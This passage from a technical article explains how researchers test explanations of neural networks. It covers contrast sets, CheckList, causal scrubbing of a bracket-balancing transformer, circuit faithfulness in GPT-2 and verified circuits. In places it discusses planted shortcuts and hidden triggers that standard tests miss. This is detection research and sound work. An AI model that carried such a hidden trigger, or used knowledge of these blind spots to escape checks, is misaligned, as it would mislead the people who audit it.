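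| Extra phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The ordinary test missed this because the exceptions are so rare. The 261 exceptions make up 0.07% of the MNLI training set. If they are equally rare among the 9,815 pairs used for the ordinary test, there are about seven of them. A copy that got all seven wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, while the scores of the 100 copies varied by 1.2 points for other reasons.

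Two networks that give different answers to the same input must compute something different. The copies' equal test scores were consistent with a shared mechanism, but their different answers to the contrast items rule it out. Those answers do not show how much the mechanisms differ. Two copies might represent the sentences in the same way and differ only in their threshold for answering "yes".

Evidence from the weights suggests a larger difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a study by Juneja and colleagues (2022), which found that the copies that did well on the overlap items and those that failed lie in separate basins. These are regions of low error in the space of possible weights, with higher error between them. Grouping the copies by basin gives essentially the same result as grouping them by their scores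 on these items. This supports the view that training found two kinds of solution, though it does not show how either works.

### What ten items can decide

Because a contrast test only has to separate the hypotheses, not cover all inputs, very few items may be enough. Suppose that a researcher has ten pairs with full word overlap and the correct answer "no", and considers two hypotheses:

- **Grammar:** the classifier uses sentence structure and gets each item right with probability 0.9.
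- **Overlap:** the classifier uses the shortcut and gets each item right with probability 0.1.

The classifier gets two of the ten right. There are 45 ways to choose which two, so the probability of this result is

45 × 0.9^2 × 0.1^8 ≈ 0.00000036 under the grammar hypothesis

45 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^8 ≈ 0.19 under the overlap hypothesis

The second figure is about 531,000 (9^6) times the first. A researcher who thought the grammar hypothesis a thousand times more likely than the overlap hypothesis before the test should now favour overlap by about 531 to 1.

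The same ten items would provide very little information about how often the classifier fails. If it got all of them right, the result would favour grammar by 9^10 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. But by the calculation behind the rule of three, its failure rate on items of this kind could still be as high as 26%.

The calculation also treats the items as independent, so they should come from different templates. Ten subject-object swaps that differ only in their nouns may provide little more evidence than one.

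The ratio compares only the hypotheses the researcher has named. A classifier guessing at random would get exactly two right with probability 0.044, so the result favours overlap over guessing by only 4.4 to 1. Testing more items would distinguish overlap from guessing, but it cannot distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same answers.

HANS cannot distinguish a classifier that uses word overlap from one that answers "yes" to any pair of short, simple sentences about doctors, lawyers and actors. Both would get the same scores, because in all 30,000 HANS pairs every word of the second sentence appears in the first. A tester could try to separate them with the pair "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The actor visited the lawyer". The overlap shortcut gives no reason to answer "yes" here, but the other rule does.

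The shortcut also cannot fully explain BERT's performance, because it makes predictions only for pairs with full overlap, which are about 0.6% of MNLI training pairs. BERT must use other rules to reach 84% accuracy, and HANS was not designed to find them. A hidden trigger, such as the opening numbers that make the list program return the smallest number, is even harder to find with this kind of test.

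### Tests that need less suspicion

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, tried to make contrast tests less dependent on one person's suspicion of a particular shortcut. Experts on the task take items from an existing test and make a small change to each that usually changes the correct answer. The original and its altered versions form a contrast set. The experts do not need to name a shortcut, and they work without looking at a model's answers so that the items don't target one model's weaknesses.

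Gardner and colleagues did this for ten collections, mostly at a cost of one to three minutes per item. Besides accuracy, they measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every altered version right:

| Task | Original items | Altered items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
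| Is a sentence about two photographs true? (NLVR2) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? (UD English) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The researchers also tested themselves on four of the collections, and no one answered items they had written. On film reviews, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the altered versions. The largest drop was 6.8 points, on a reading task, so the altered items were at most slightly harder for people.

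The last row of the table shows what consistency adds to accuracy. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A program that ignored the end of the sentence would give the same answer for both sentences and be right about one of them, so over many such pairs its accuracy would be 50% and its consistency zero. The figures in the table imply that the actual program was right on exactly one sentence in 114 of the 150 pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it mostly relied on a fixed preference for one word over the other.

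*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* states that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". They can show that a model departs from the correct rule near a tested item, but they can't show that it follows the rule, because nobody can write out every possible change to the item.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted another idea from software testing. Their method, CheckList, gives testers a grid with abilities such as negation or handling names along one side and types of test along the other. One type consists of simple items with known answers. The other two compare a model's outputs before and after a change, so they work even when nobody has labelled the original text:

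- **An invariance test** makes a change that should not affect the output. When Ribeiro and colleagues replaced one place name with another in tweets to airlines, Google's commercial service for judging sentiment changed its verdict in 20.8% of cases.
- **A directional test** makes a change that should move the output one way or not at all. When they added a negative remark such as "You are lame", the same service rated the tweet as noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

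Neither type of test is enough alone. A program that always gave the same answer would pass every invariance test and this directional test, which only requires that the rating not rise. Testing the program on items with known answers would reveal the problem.

CheckList also tested RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind as BERT, which classified whether two questions from a website were duplicates with 91.3% accuracy. RoBERTa labelled every pair like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as duplicates, although the questions are different. The word-overlap shortcut would explain this error, but not the error on pairs like "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?" These questions mean the same thing and contain the same words, yet RoBERTa labelled every pair of this type as different. The tests therefore ruled out both correct understanding and the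 simple shortcut, but did not identify the rule RoBERTa actually used.

This kind of grid cannot list every hypothesis, but it seems to help people think of more. In one user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. In another, a team found new bugs in a commercial product it had already tested extensively.

These scores are for models from 2019 and 2020 and don't show how current language models perform. But researchers still use matched inputs, both to swap activations between two runs of a network and to compare a language model's answers with and without a planted hint in the prompt.

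### Explanations that highlight the input

If contrast tests can only check for shortcuts that somebody has named, engineers need another way to identify possible shortcuts. One option is a highlighting method, which marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output. For example, a highlighted hospital label on an X-ray might alert an engineer to a shortcut they had never considered.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, on networks in which they had planted shortcuts. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each experiment they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a network could recognise the class from that feature alone.

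To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they ran what amounts to a contrast test. For example, they put the tag on images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the tagged class, they counted the network as faulty. To count as normal, a network had to change its classification of fewer than 10% of the images for every addition they tried.

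When the tag was present, highlighting usually marked it, but often did so for normal networks too. The researchers compared each highlighted image with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs and the simplest highlighting method, faulty networks averaged 0.71 and normal ones 0.76, so an engineer who trusted the highlights would have suspected the networks that ignored the tag at least as much as those that relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

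The task is harder when an engineer has only images without the tag. For this case, Adebayo and colleagues compared the highlights from faulty and normal networks and concluded that the highlights gave no warning. Their figures are difficult to interpret. For three of the four highlighting methods, the similarity between the two sets of highlights was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak by the paper's own scale, so the highlights did differ. But an engineer with one network has no normal one to compare it with, and may not know which differences matter.

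A study with 200 participants addressed the question more directly. Each rated how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for the faulty classifier were:

| Explanation shown | No warning about shortcuts | Warned about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
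| Influence of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, explanations made people more cautious, but no group clearly rejected the classifier. The only group that clearly rejected it had been warned and had seen scores for how much the output depended on particular concepts. To get these scores, a user must choose each concept and supply example images of it, so someone must already have thought of the shortcut to test for it.

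Adebayo and colleagues tested only image classifiers. For text, they cite Bastings and colleagues (2021), who found that how well highlighting works depends on the task and the shortcut.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replied that explanations may contain signs of a shortcut that are invisible to people. The researchers replaced the human judge with a second network. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal classifiers on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the second network to tell from explanations whether a classifier was faulty, using 70 classifiers of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

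From highlighted images, the second network was right 72 to 83% of the time on one collection of shapes and at least 98% of the time on the other. Guessing would have been right half the time. On the second collection, the network did almost as well with images from unrelated classes that had no planted feature. The researchers saw nothing unusual in the highlights on those images.

The explanations therefore did contain information about the shortcut, at least for these simple images. However, the second network had learned from 70 classifiers with the same planted shortcut, all labelled as faulty. Cardozo and colleagues call the shortcut unknown because the user doesn't know it, but whoever builds such a detector must know it to make the training examples. Cardozo and colleagues did not test whether a detector trained on one shortcut would recognise another.

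## A bracket checker: testing an explanation by swapping activations

Highlighting the parts of an input that matter doesn't reveal what a network does with them. A mechanistic explanation specifies what each component computes, so researchers can test it by intervening on those components. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, introduced a systematic way to do this. One of its test cases was a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced.

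A string is balanced if every opening bracket can be paired with a later closing one, with no brackets left over. For example, "(())" is balanced, but "())(" is not. The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each and reads strings of up to 40 brackets. On randomly generated strings, 26% of which are balanced, it is right 99.99% of the time.

### The proposed algorithm

The researchers had studied the network before and believed that it works from right to left. At each position, it calculates what proportion of the brackets from there to the end are opening brackets. It then applies two tests:

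- **Count test:** over the whole string, the proportion is exactly one half.
- **Depth test:** the proportion is never above one half at any position.

A string is balanced only if it passes both the count test and the depth test. For "())(", the proportions from right to left are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The string passes the count test but fails the depth test at the last bracket, which is never closed. For "()))", the proportions are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, so the string passes the depth test but fails the count test.

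The explanation assigns each step to a part of the network:

| Step | Component |
|---|---|
| Calculate the proportion at every position | one head in the first layer |
| Turn the proportions into pass or fail | the multilayer perceptrons in the first two layers |
| Carry the result of the count test to the output | one head in the second layer and one in the third (the "count heads") |
| Combine the depth results from all positions | the other head in the third layer (the "depth head") |

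### Swapping what should be interchangeable

If the count heads carry only the result of the count test, their output for one string should be as good as their output for any other string with the same result. Causal scrubbing makes every swap of this kind that the explanation permits, all at once:

1. Choose a reference string, for example "(())", which passes both tests.
2. For each count head, draw a random string with the same result on the count test, and use the head's output for that string.
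3. For the depth head, do the same with a string that matches the reference on the depth test.
4. For everything else that feeds directly into the answer, use the activations from a random string, because the explanation treats these parts as irrelevant.
5. Compare the resulting answer with the correct answer for the reference string.

The network never processes the reference string itself. If the explanation is right, its answer should still be correct, because the swaps preserve all the information that matters.

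Redwood Research prefers such swaps to setting activations to zero. A component may never produce a zero, and later components may react to one in ways that don't help explain the network's normal operation. Swapping uses only activations that the component does produce, although the combination of activations may be new to the network.

The researchers measured the damage by the network's loss, which is low when it gives a high probability to the correct answer. They put this on a scale between the original loss and the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers:

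share recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

If the random loss is 0.7, the scrubbed loss 0.2 and the original loss 0.1, the explanation recovers (0.7 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.5/0.6, or 83%.

### What the failures revealed

For the bracket network, the original loss was 0.0003 and the random loss 4.30. The team scored each version of the explanation on 2,000 scrubbed runs:

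| Version of the explanation | Scrubbed loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Count heads and depth head, as described | 0.52 | 88% |
| Count heads also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% |
| The same, with details of how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| Depth test carried out separately at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| The same, with a corrected formula for the proportion | 0.68 | 84% |
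| Both detailed accounts together | 1.22 | 72% |

The first version of the explanation allowed the count heads' output for "))((" to replace their output for "(())", because both strings contain two brackets of each kind and so pass the count test. But those heads also respond to the first bracket, and they treat a string that begins with a closing bracket as unbalanced, so the swap pushed the network towards the wrong answer. When the researchers added the first-bracket check to the explanation, the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65. They remarked that they could not have known from the first score alone that anything was missing.

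The more detailed account of the depth test did badly for a different reason. It allowed each position's input to the depth head to come from a different string, and a single false alarm among up to 40 positions makes the network answer "unbalanced". If each position had a 2% chance of a false alarm, 40 positions would produce at least one in 55% of cases. Some of the false alarms arose because the first-layer head attends slightly to brackets before its own position, whereas the explanation assumed that it attends only to those from its own position onwards. Correcting the formula for this raised the score from 77% to 84%.

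These percentages are hard to interpret on their own. One version of the explanation, in which the count heads depend on the first-layer head, recovered 88%. When the researchers replaced that head's output with its output for a random string, in effect denying the dependence, the score was still 84%, so the evidence for this step of the algorithm is the 4-point difference.

The score also depends on which baseline counts as zero. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573, less than half that of the complete explanation. With this program as the baseline instead of shuffled answers, the best version would recover 48% instead of 93%, and the complete explanation would score −113%. The negative score makes the complete explanation look worse than useless, which is also misleading, because the scrubbed network still answered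 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always saying "unbalanced". Its loss was high because it was very confident when it was wrong.

The score rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers also split the depth head's input at each position into parts and drew the parts from different strings. This made the explanation more specific, and a more specific explanation permits more swaps, so the score should have fallen or stayed the same. It rose because mixing the parts diluted the false alarms. The researchers did not accept this as an improvement, because an explanation that lets the parts come from different strings must also let them come from the same one. They suggested having an adversary choose the most damaging swaps that an explanation permits.

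Redwood Research also applied the method to a two-layer language model that continues repeated text, predicting "B" after "A B … A". In the usual explanation, one head records which token came before each position, and another uses this to find what followed the earlier "A". This explanation recovered only 35%. Adding more information paths to it raised this to 86%. At least one of the researchers later said they were unsure what such percentages meant. The team gave up interpretability research within months, partly because its explanations were so incomplete.

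### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing tests whether permitted swaps leave the network's performance intact. Geiger and colleagues developed another approach in a series of papers. It also makes swaps that should change the answer, called interchange interventions, and checks that the answer changes as predicted.

The explanation is now itself a small program, with one variable for the count test and one for the depth test. Take "()))" as the base input, which fails only the count test, and "(())" as the source, which passes both. The researcher makes the same swap twice:

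1. In the program, run the base input but set the count variable to its value for the source, which is "pass". Both tests now pass, so the program outputs "balanced".
2. In the network, run the base input but replace the output of the count heads with their output for the source. If the explanation is right, the network should also answer "balanced".

That answer is wrong for "()))", but the explanation predicts the error, so seeing it supports the explanation. An explanation that attributed the count test to the wrong heads would probably fail here, because swapping those heads' output would leave the answer at "unbalanced".

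In the general theory, called causal abstraction, a program is a causal abstraction of a network if a fixed mapping connects the program's variables to parts of the network and every interchange intervention has the same effect in both. The program may leave out detail. For example, a variable defined as "the list in sorted order" covers any method the network uses to sort the list, so the test cannot distinguish between methods unless the program includes their intermediate steps.

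The definition covers all pairs of inputs, but researchers can test only some of them, so they report how often the network and the program agree on those. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of exactly 40 brackets, which makes about 1.2 × 10^24 pairs of base and source for each variable.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers often explain a language model by identifying a circuit and describing roughly what its parts do, without giving a full program. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) sets out three criteria for judging a circuit and applies them to GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads.

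Their task was to supply the missing name at the end of a sentence. In one example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 heads, which mainly carry out three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
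2. Others use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. A final group, the name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To find the name movers, the researchers started at the output and worked backwards. They replaced the signal a head sends directly to the output with the signal from a sentence with three unrelated names, and looked for heads where this reduced the model's preference for the right answer. They then tested whether these heads copy names in general. When they applied a name mover's weights directly to a name, that name was among its top five outputs in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

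To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences that have the same structure but three unrelated names. The average preserves the fact that a name occurs at a certain place but removes which name it is. They judged the result by three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs the task as well as the whole network. This is narrower than faithfulness as a match between an explanation and the computation behind the output.
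- **Completeness:** the circuit contains every component that the network uses for the task.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no component that is irrelevant to the task.

A circuit can be faithful without being complete. GPT-2 small has backup name movers, which copy the name only when the regular ones are missing. A circuit without the backups would still perform well, since they normally do little. A researcher can reveal the omission by removing the regular name movers from both the circuit and the whole network, because the network can then use its backups and the circuit can't. A full test of completeness would make this comparison for every set of heads in the circuit. With 26 heads there are 2^26 sets, or about 67 million, so in practice researchers have to sample or search.

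The circuit did much better on these criteria than a simpler one that was also faithful, but Wang and colleagues report that it failed the most challenging tests. The circuit also covers only attention heads. The researchers left all the multilayer perceptrons running, and the model could no longer do the task when they removed all those after the first layer. The 26 heads therefore rely on components that the explanation does not describe.

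Later work often measures faithfulness on a scale like the one for causal scrubbing, where 1 means that the circuit matches the whole network and 0 means that it does no better than the network with every component switched off. The score needs a baseline, since a random set of components might do nearly as well. Shi and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for circuits. In a simple test of this kind, a researcher compares the circuit with 99 random ones of the same size. A circuit that is no better than the random ones has only a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest.

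Mueller and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare interpretability methods. One part scores how well each method finds circuits, and the other scores how well it finds where a network stores a particular variable of an algorithm. A good score is evidence that a method works on the benchmark's models and prompts, but a circuit found in another model or on other prompts needs its own tests.

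### The tests also sample inputs

Researchers calculate all these scores from a sample of inputs, which brings back the problem explanations were meant to solve. Suppose the bracket network had a hidden branch that made it answer "balanced" for one particular unbalanced string of 40 brackets. A sample of 100,000 random strings of that length would have about a 1 in 11 million chance of including it. If the sample missed that string, the branch would stay off for both the reference strings and the strings that supply the swapped activations, so leaving the branch out of an explanation would not lower its score.

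Averaging causes a further problem, because errors can cancel. Suppose that a network should output a + b, where b is 1 or −1 with equal probability, but that its answer is always 2 too high. According to a false explanation, it ignores b. To test this, a researcher replaces b with a random draw:

- In half of all cases b stays the same, and the error is still 2.
- In a quarter of cases −1 replaces 1, and the error falls to 0.
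- In a quarter of cases 1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100%. Comparing the outputs for each input separately would reveal the mistake. Redwood Research chose averages because an explanation required to match every output would also have to account for random quirks of the network. The danger is greatest when a network performs poorly, since a false explanation can then improve some answers while making others worse.

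Circuits found in language models often fail when the inputs change slightly. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, of up to 8 billion parameters, and tested it on related variants. Both circuits worked on each other's variant about as well as that variant's own circuit in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of them did, and in 7 neither did.

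One task gives the model a list of objects and boxes, such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", and asks what one of the boxes contains. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for questions about the first object on the list. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, a drop that a researcher who tested it only on the first object would have missed.

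A high score also doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, the usual method returned one circuit, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both of these circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the boxes circuit. The method averages each connection's importance over all the examples, so it cannot return two circuits even if the network uses two. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for them before looking for circuits, though they treat the groups only as hypotheses about different mechanisms.

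Mechanisms can also compete on the same input. *Failure by Interference* examined how language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters balance brackets, which they still sometimes get wrong. Some attention heads and neurons reliably favour the right bracket across a wide range of inputs, while others are less reliable and favour wrong ones. Errors occur when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. An explanation that described only the reliable components might fit all the correct answers but fail to predict the errors.

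Researchers can reduce these risks by testing an explanation on inputs that played no part in developing it. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes how well an explanation fits the data used to develop it from how well it fits new data, and treats fit to new data as one of the most important reasons to prefer one explanation to another. In the bracket study, the researchers were looking for the causes of bad scores when they noticed that the marker at the end of the string carries information about the last bracket. They added this to the explanation and the score improved. The addition may well be true, but the improved score is weak evidence for it because scores on the same strings prompted the addition. New strings would be a better test, though they would still be only a sample of the possible inputs.

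### Circuits with a proof

A verifier can check a whole region of inputs instead of a sample. In February 2026, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used one to find circuits with three kinds of guarantee. The first two concern agreement between the circuit and the network:

- **Input robustness:** for every input in a continuous region, the outputs of the circuit and the whole network differ by no more than a set tolerance. The rest of the network is fixed at constant values, such as zero.
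- **Patching robustness:** for each of a set of chosen inputs, the outputs stay within the tolerance whatever activations the rest of the network supplies, as long as some input in a continuous region could produce them.

The second guarantee deals with the arbitrary choice between zeros, averages and swapped activations, because it covers a whole range of replacements.

Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and a copy reduced to the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier must prove that their outputs never differ by more than the tolerance. For patching robustness, the two halves receive different inputs, and the copy takes the activations outside the circuit from the full network. They used α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition, to produce the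 proofs.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. The usual version removes a component if the circuit still agrees with the network on sampled inputs, while the proved version removes it only if the verifier can show that they agree over the whole region. Hadad and colleagues compared the two versions on image networks from the verification literature, finding 100 circuits of each kind for each collection of images. The components were single neurons for the handwritten digits and image filters for the other collections.

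| Images | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Average size, sampled and proved | Average time, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 components | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
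| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits hold over the region by construction. In every collection, more than half of the sampled circuits failed, although they had agreed with the network on the samples and were only slightly smaller than the proved ones. Patching gave a similar result, with between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages staying within the tolerance for all the replacements in the range. Finding a proved circuit took between 3 and 90 minutes on average.

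If a hidden branch changed the network's output by more than the tolerance anywhere in the region, a circuit without that branch would fail verification. But the regions are small neighbourhoods around known images, as in the verification competition, and exclude most new images. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. The proof shows that about 19 filters reproduce the output of an image network, but someone still has to work out what the filters compute and whether the output is correct.

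### Minimal circuits

The third guarantee is about size. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network that has two input bits, x1 and x2, and six components. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| A | x2 |
| B and C | x1 |
| D and E | 1 if x1 and x2 differ, otherwise 0 |
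| F | always 0 |

B and C cancel each other, as do D and E, so the output always equals x2. The four grades, from weakest to strongest, are:

- **Quasi-minimal:** removing at least one of the components would break the circuit. All six together qualify, because the output would be wrong without A.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component would break it. A to E qualify.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of components would break it. B and D qualify, because together they give x2 and neither does so alone.
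- **Cardinally minimal:** no smaller circuit exists. A alone qualifies.

A search that removes one component at a time drops F and then gets stuck with five components, although one would be enough. To get from five to three, it would have to remove a pair at once, such as B and C. It gets stuck because adding a component can break a working circuit, as adding B to A does. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if a circuit has to meet both robustness guarantees, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of possible activations is also possible. Under these conditions, the one-at-a-time search always ends in a subset-minimal circuit.

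Finding the smallest possible circuit is harder. Their method looks for small groups of components where every working circuit must include at least one component from each group. It then looks for the smallest set that does the same. The size of that set is a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. In some runs, the simple search found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

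Even this does not always identify a single mechanism. In the toy network, A alone reproduces the output for all four possible inputs, and so does the pair B and D. A copies x2, while B and D together recover it from x1 and whether the two bits differ.

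## Small logic networks: rival explanations that pass the same tests

Trained networks can also contain several circuits that reproduce the same output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to let the researchers list the possible explanations and check them all against the usual criteria.

Their main example computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It could build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could rule out the cases where both inputs are 1 and where both are 0. An explanation must specify which gates the network uses and which neurons compute them.

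### Counting the explanations

Researchers usually look for such an explanation in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both:

- **Circuit first:** They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate. A labelling is valid if a cut-off can divide each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that match its gate.
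- **Algorithm first:** They took a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. A match is perfect if every interchange intervention has the same effect on the network as on the formula.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations. For the algorithm-first search, the researchers tried only two formulas on this network. Both matched perfectly, and they could be placed in the network in 159 ways. In another XOR network of the same size, the researchers tried all 56 formulas up to a certain depth, and four matched.

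One circuit in that other network shows how the conflicts arise. Call the two neurons in its last hidden layer P and Q. The cut-offs that Méloux and colleagues list imply that each neuron has three levels of activation:

| Inputs | P | Q | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | middle | middle | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | lowest | highest | 1 |
| Both 1 | highest | lowest | 0 |

If the cut-off for P lies just above its lowest level, P is 1 when the inputs are equal. If the cut-off for Q lies just below its highest level, Q is 1 when the inputs differ. With these cut-offs, the output neuron could be computing "not P" and ignoring Q, or copying Q and ignoring P. Both labels are valid, and the circuit has 24 valid labellings in total.

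These two labels make conflicting claims about what causes the output. An intervention could distinguish between them. Suppose both inputs are 0 and a researcher forces P down to its lowest level. If the output is "not P", it should change to 1, and if it is a copy of Q, it should stay at 0. The check for valid labellings does not include this experiment, because P and Q never take this combination of values in normal operation.

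Some of the conflicts are less serious. With a higher cut-off, P means "both inputs are 1" instead of "the inputs are equal". But P has three levels, so it carries both pieces of information, and each label leaves out one of them. The totals are therefore large partly because every neuron is described with a single bit. On the other hand, the circuit-first search missed some explanations because it ignored gates spread over several neurons.

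### Larger networks

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks in which they found no explanation. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

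They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers, which contain only ten neurons, had 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers could not search the earlier layers, but if those contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but there is a mathematical reason to expect rival circuits for the same behaviour. If three components add 3, 5 and 8 to an answer's score, the third contributes as much as the first two together. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) extends this idea to prove that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some must give nearly equal totals, and a small difference does not matter if the right answer leads by a clear margin.

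Experiments have given conflicting results on how much these rivals differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits in Pythia language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines how circuit evidence changes with defensible choices of analysis, found that its circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with others did.

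### When the map does the work

A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so swapping single neurons does not isolate it. Researchers therefore often use distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues. It applies a reversible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, swaps some of the resulting numbers for those from another input, and then reverses the function. The researcher trains the map so that the swaps have the effects that a proposed algorithm predicts. The map is usually linear, in practice a rotation, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

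Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without the restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
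- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Under the second condition, the activations identify the input, so an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. It can match the swapped values to the inputs they came from, and those inputs to the output the algorithm would give. Under the third condition, some activations produce this output, and the map can supply them. The map then carries out the algorithm, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network performs the task.

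The theorem does not apply to untrained networks, because they fail the last condition. Sutter and colleagues tested these networks experimentally, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task of supplying the missing name. They compared the models with a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights at every size. It also partly matched the two smallest trained models, although neither had learned the task.

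In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. Two of the proposed algorithms fitted the early layers much better than the third with linear maps, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps. A researcher's conclusion about where the network stores a variable would therefore depend on the choice of map. One algorithm, which only copies the first item, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was not powerful enough for it.

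The maps with perfect scores on the naming task worked on new sentences, but failed when none of the names in those sentences had appeared in the maps' training data. Linear maps also followed the progress of the 410-million-parameter model much more closely, coming close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify the intuition that this favours linear maps. Linear maps may also have learned part of the task, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

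### The patching illusion

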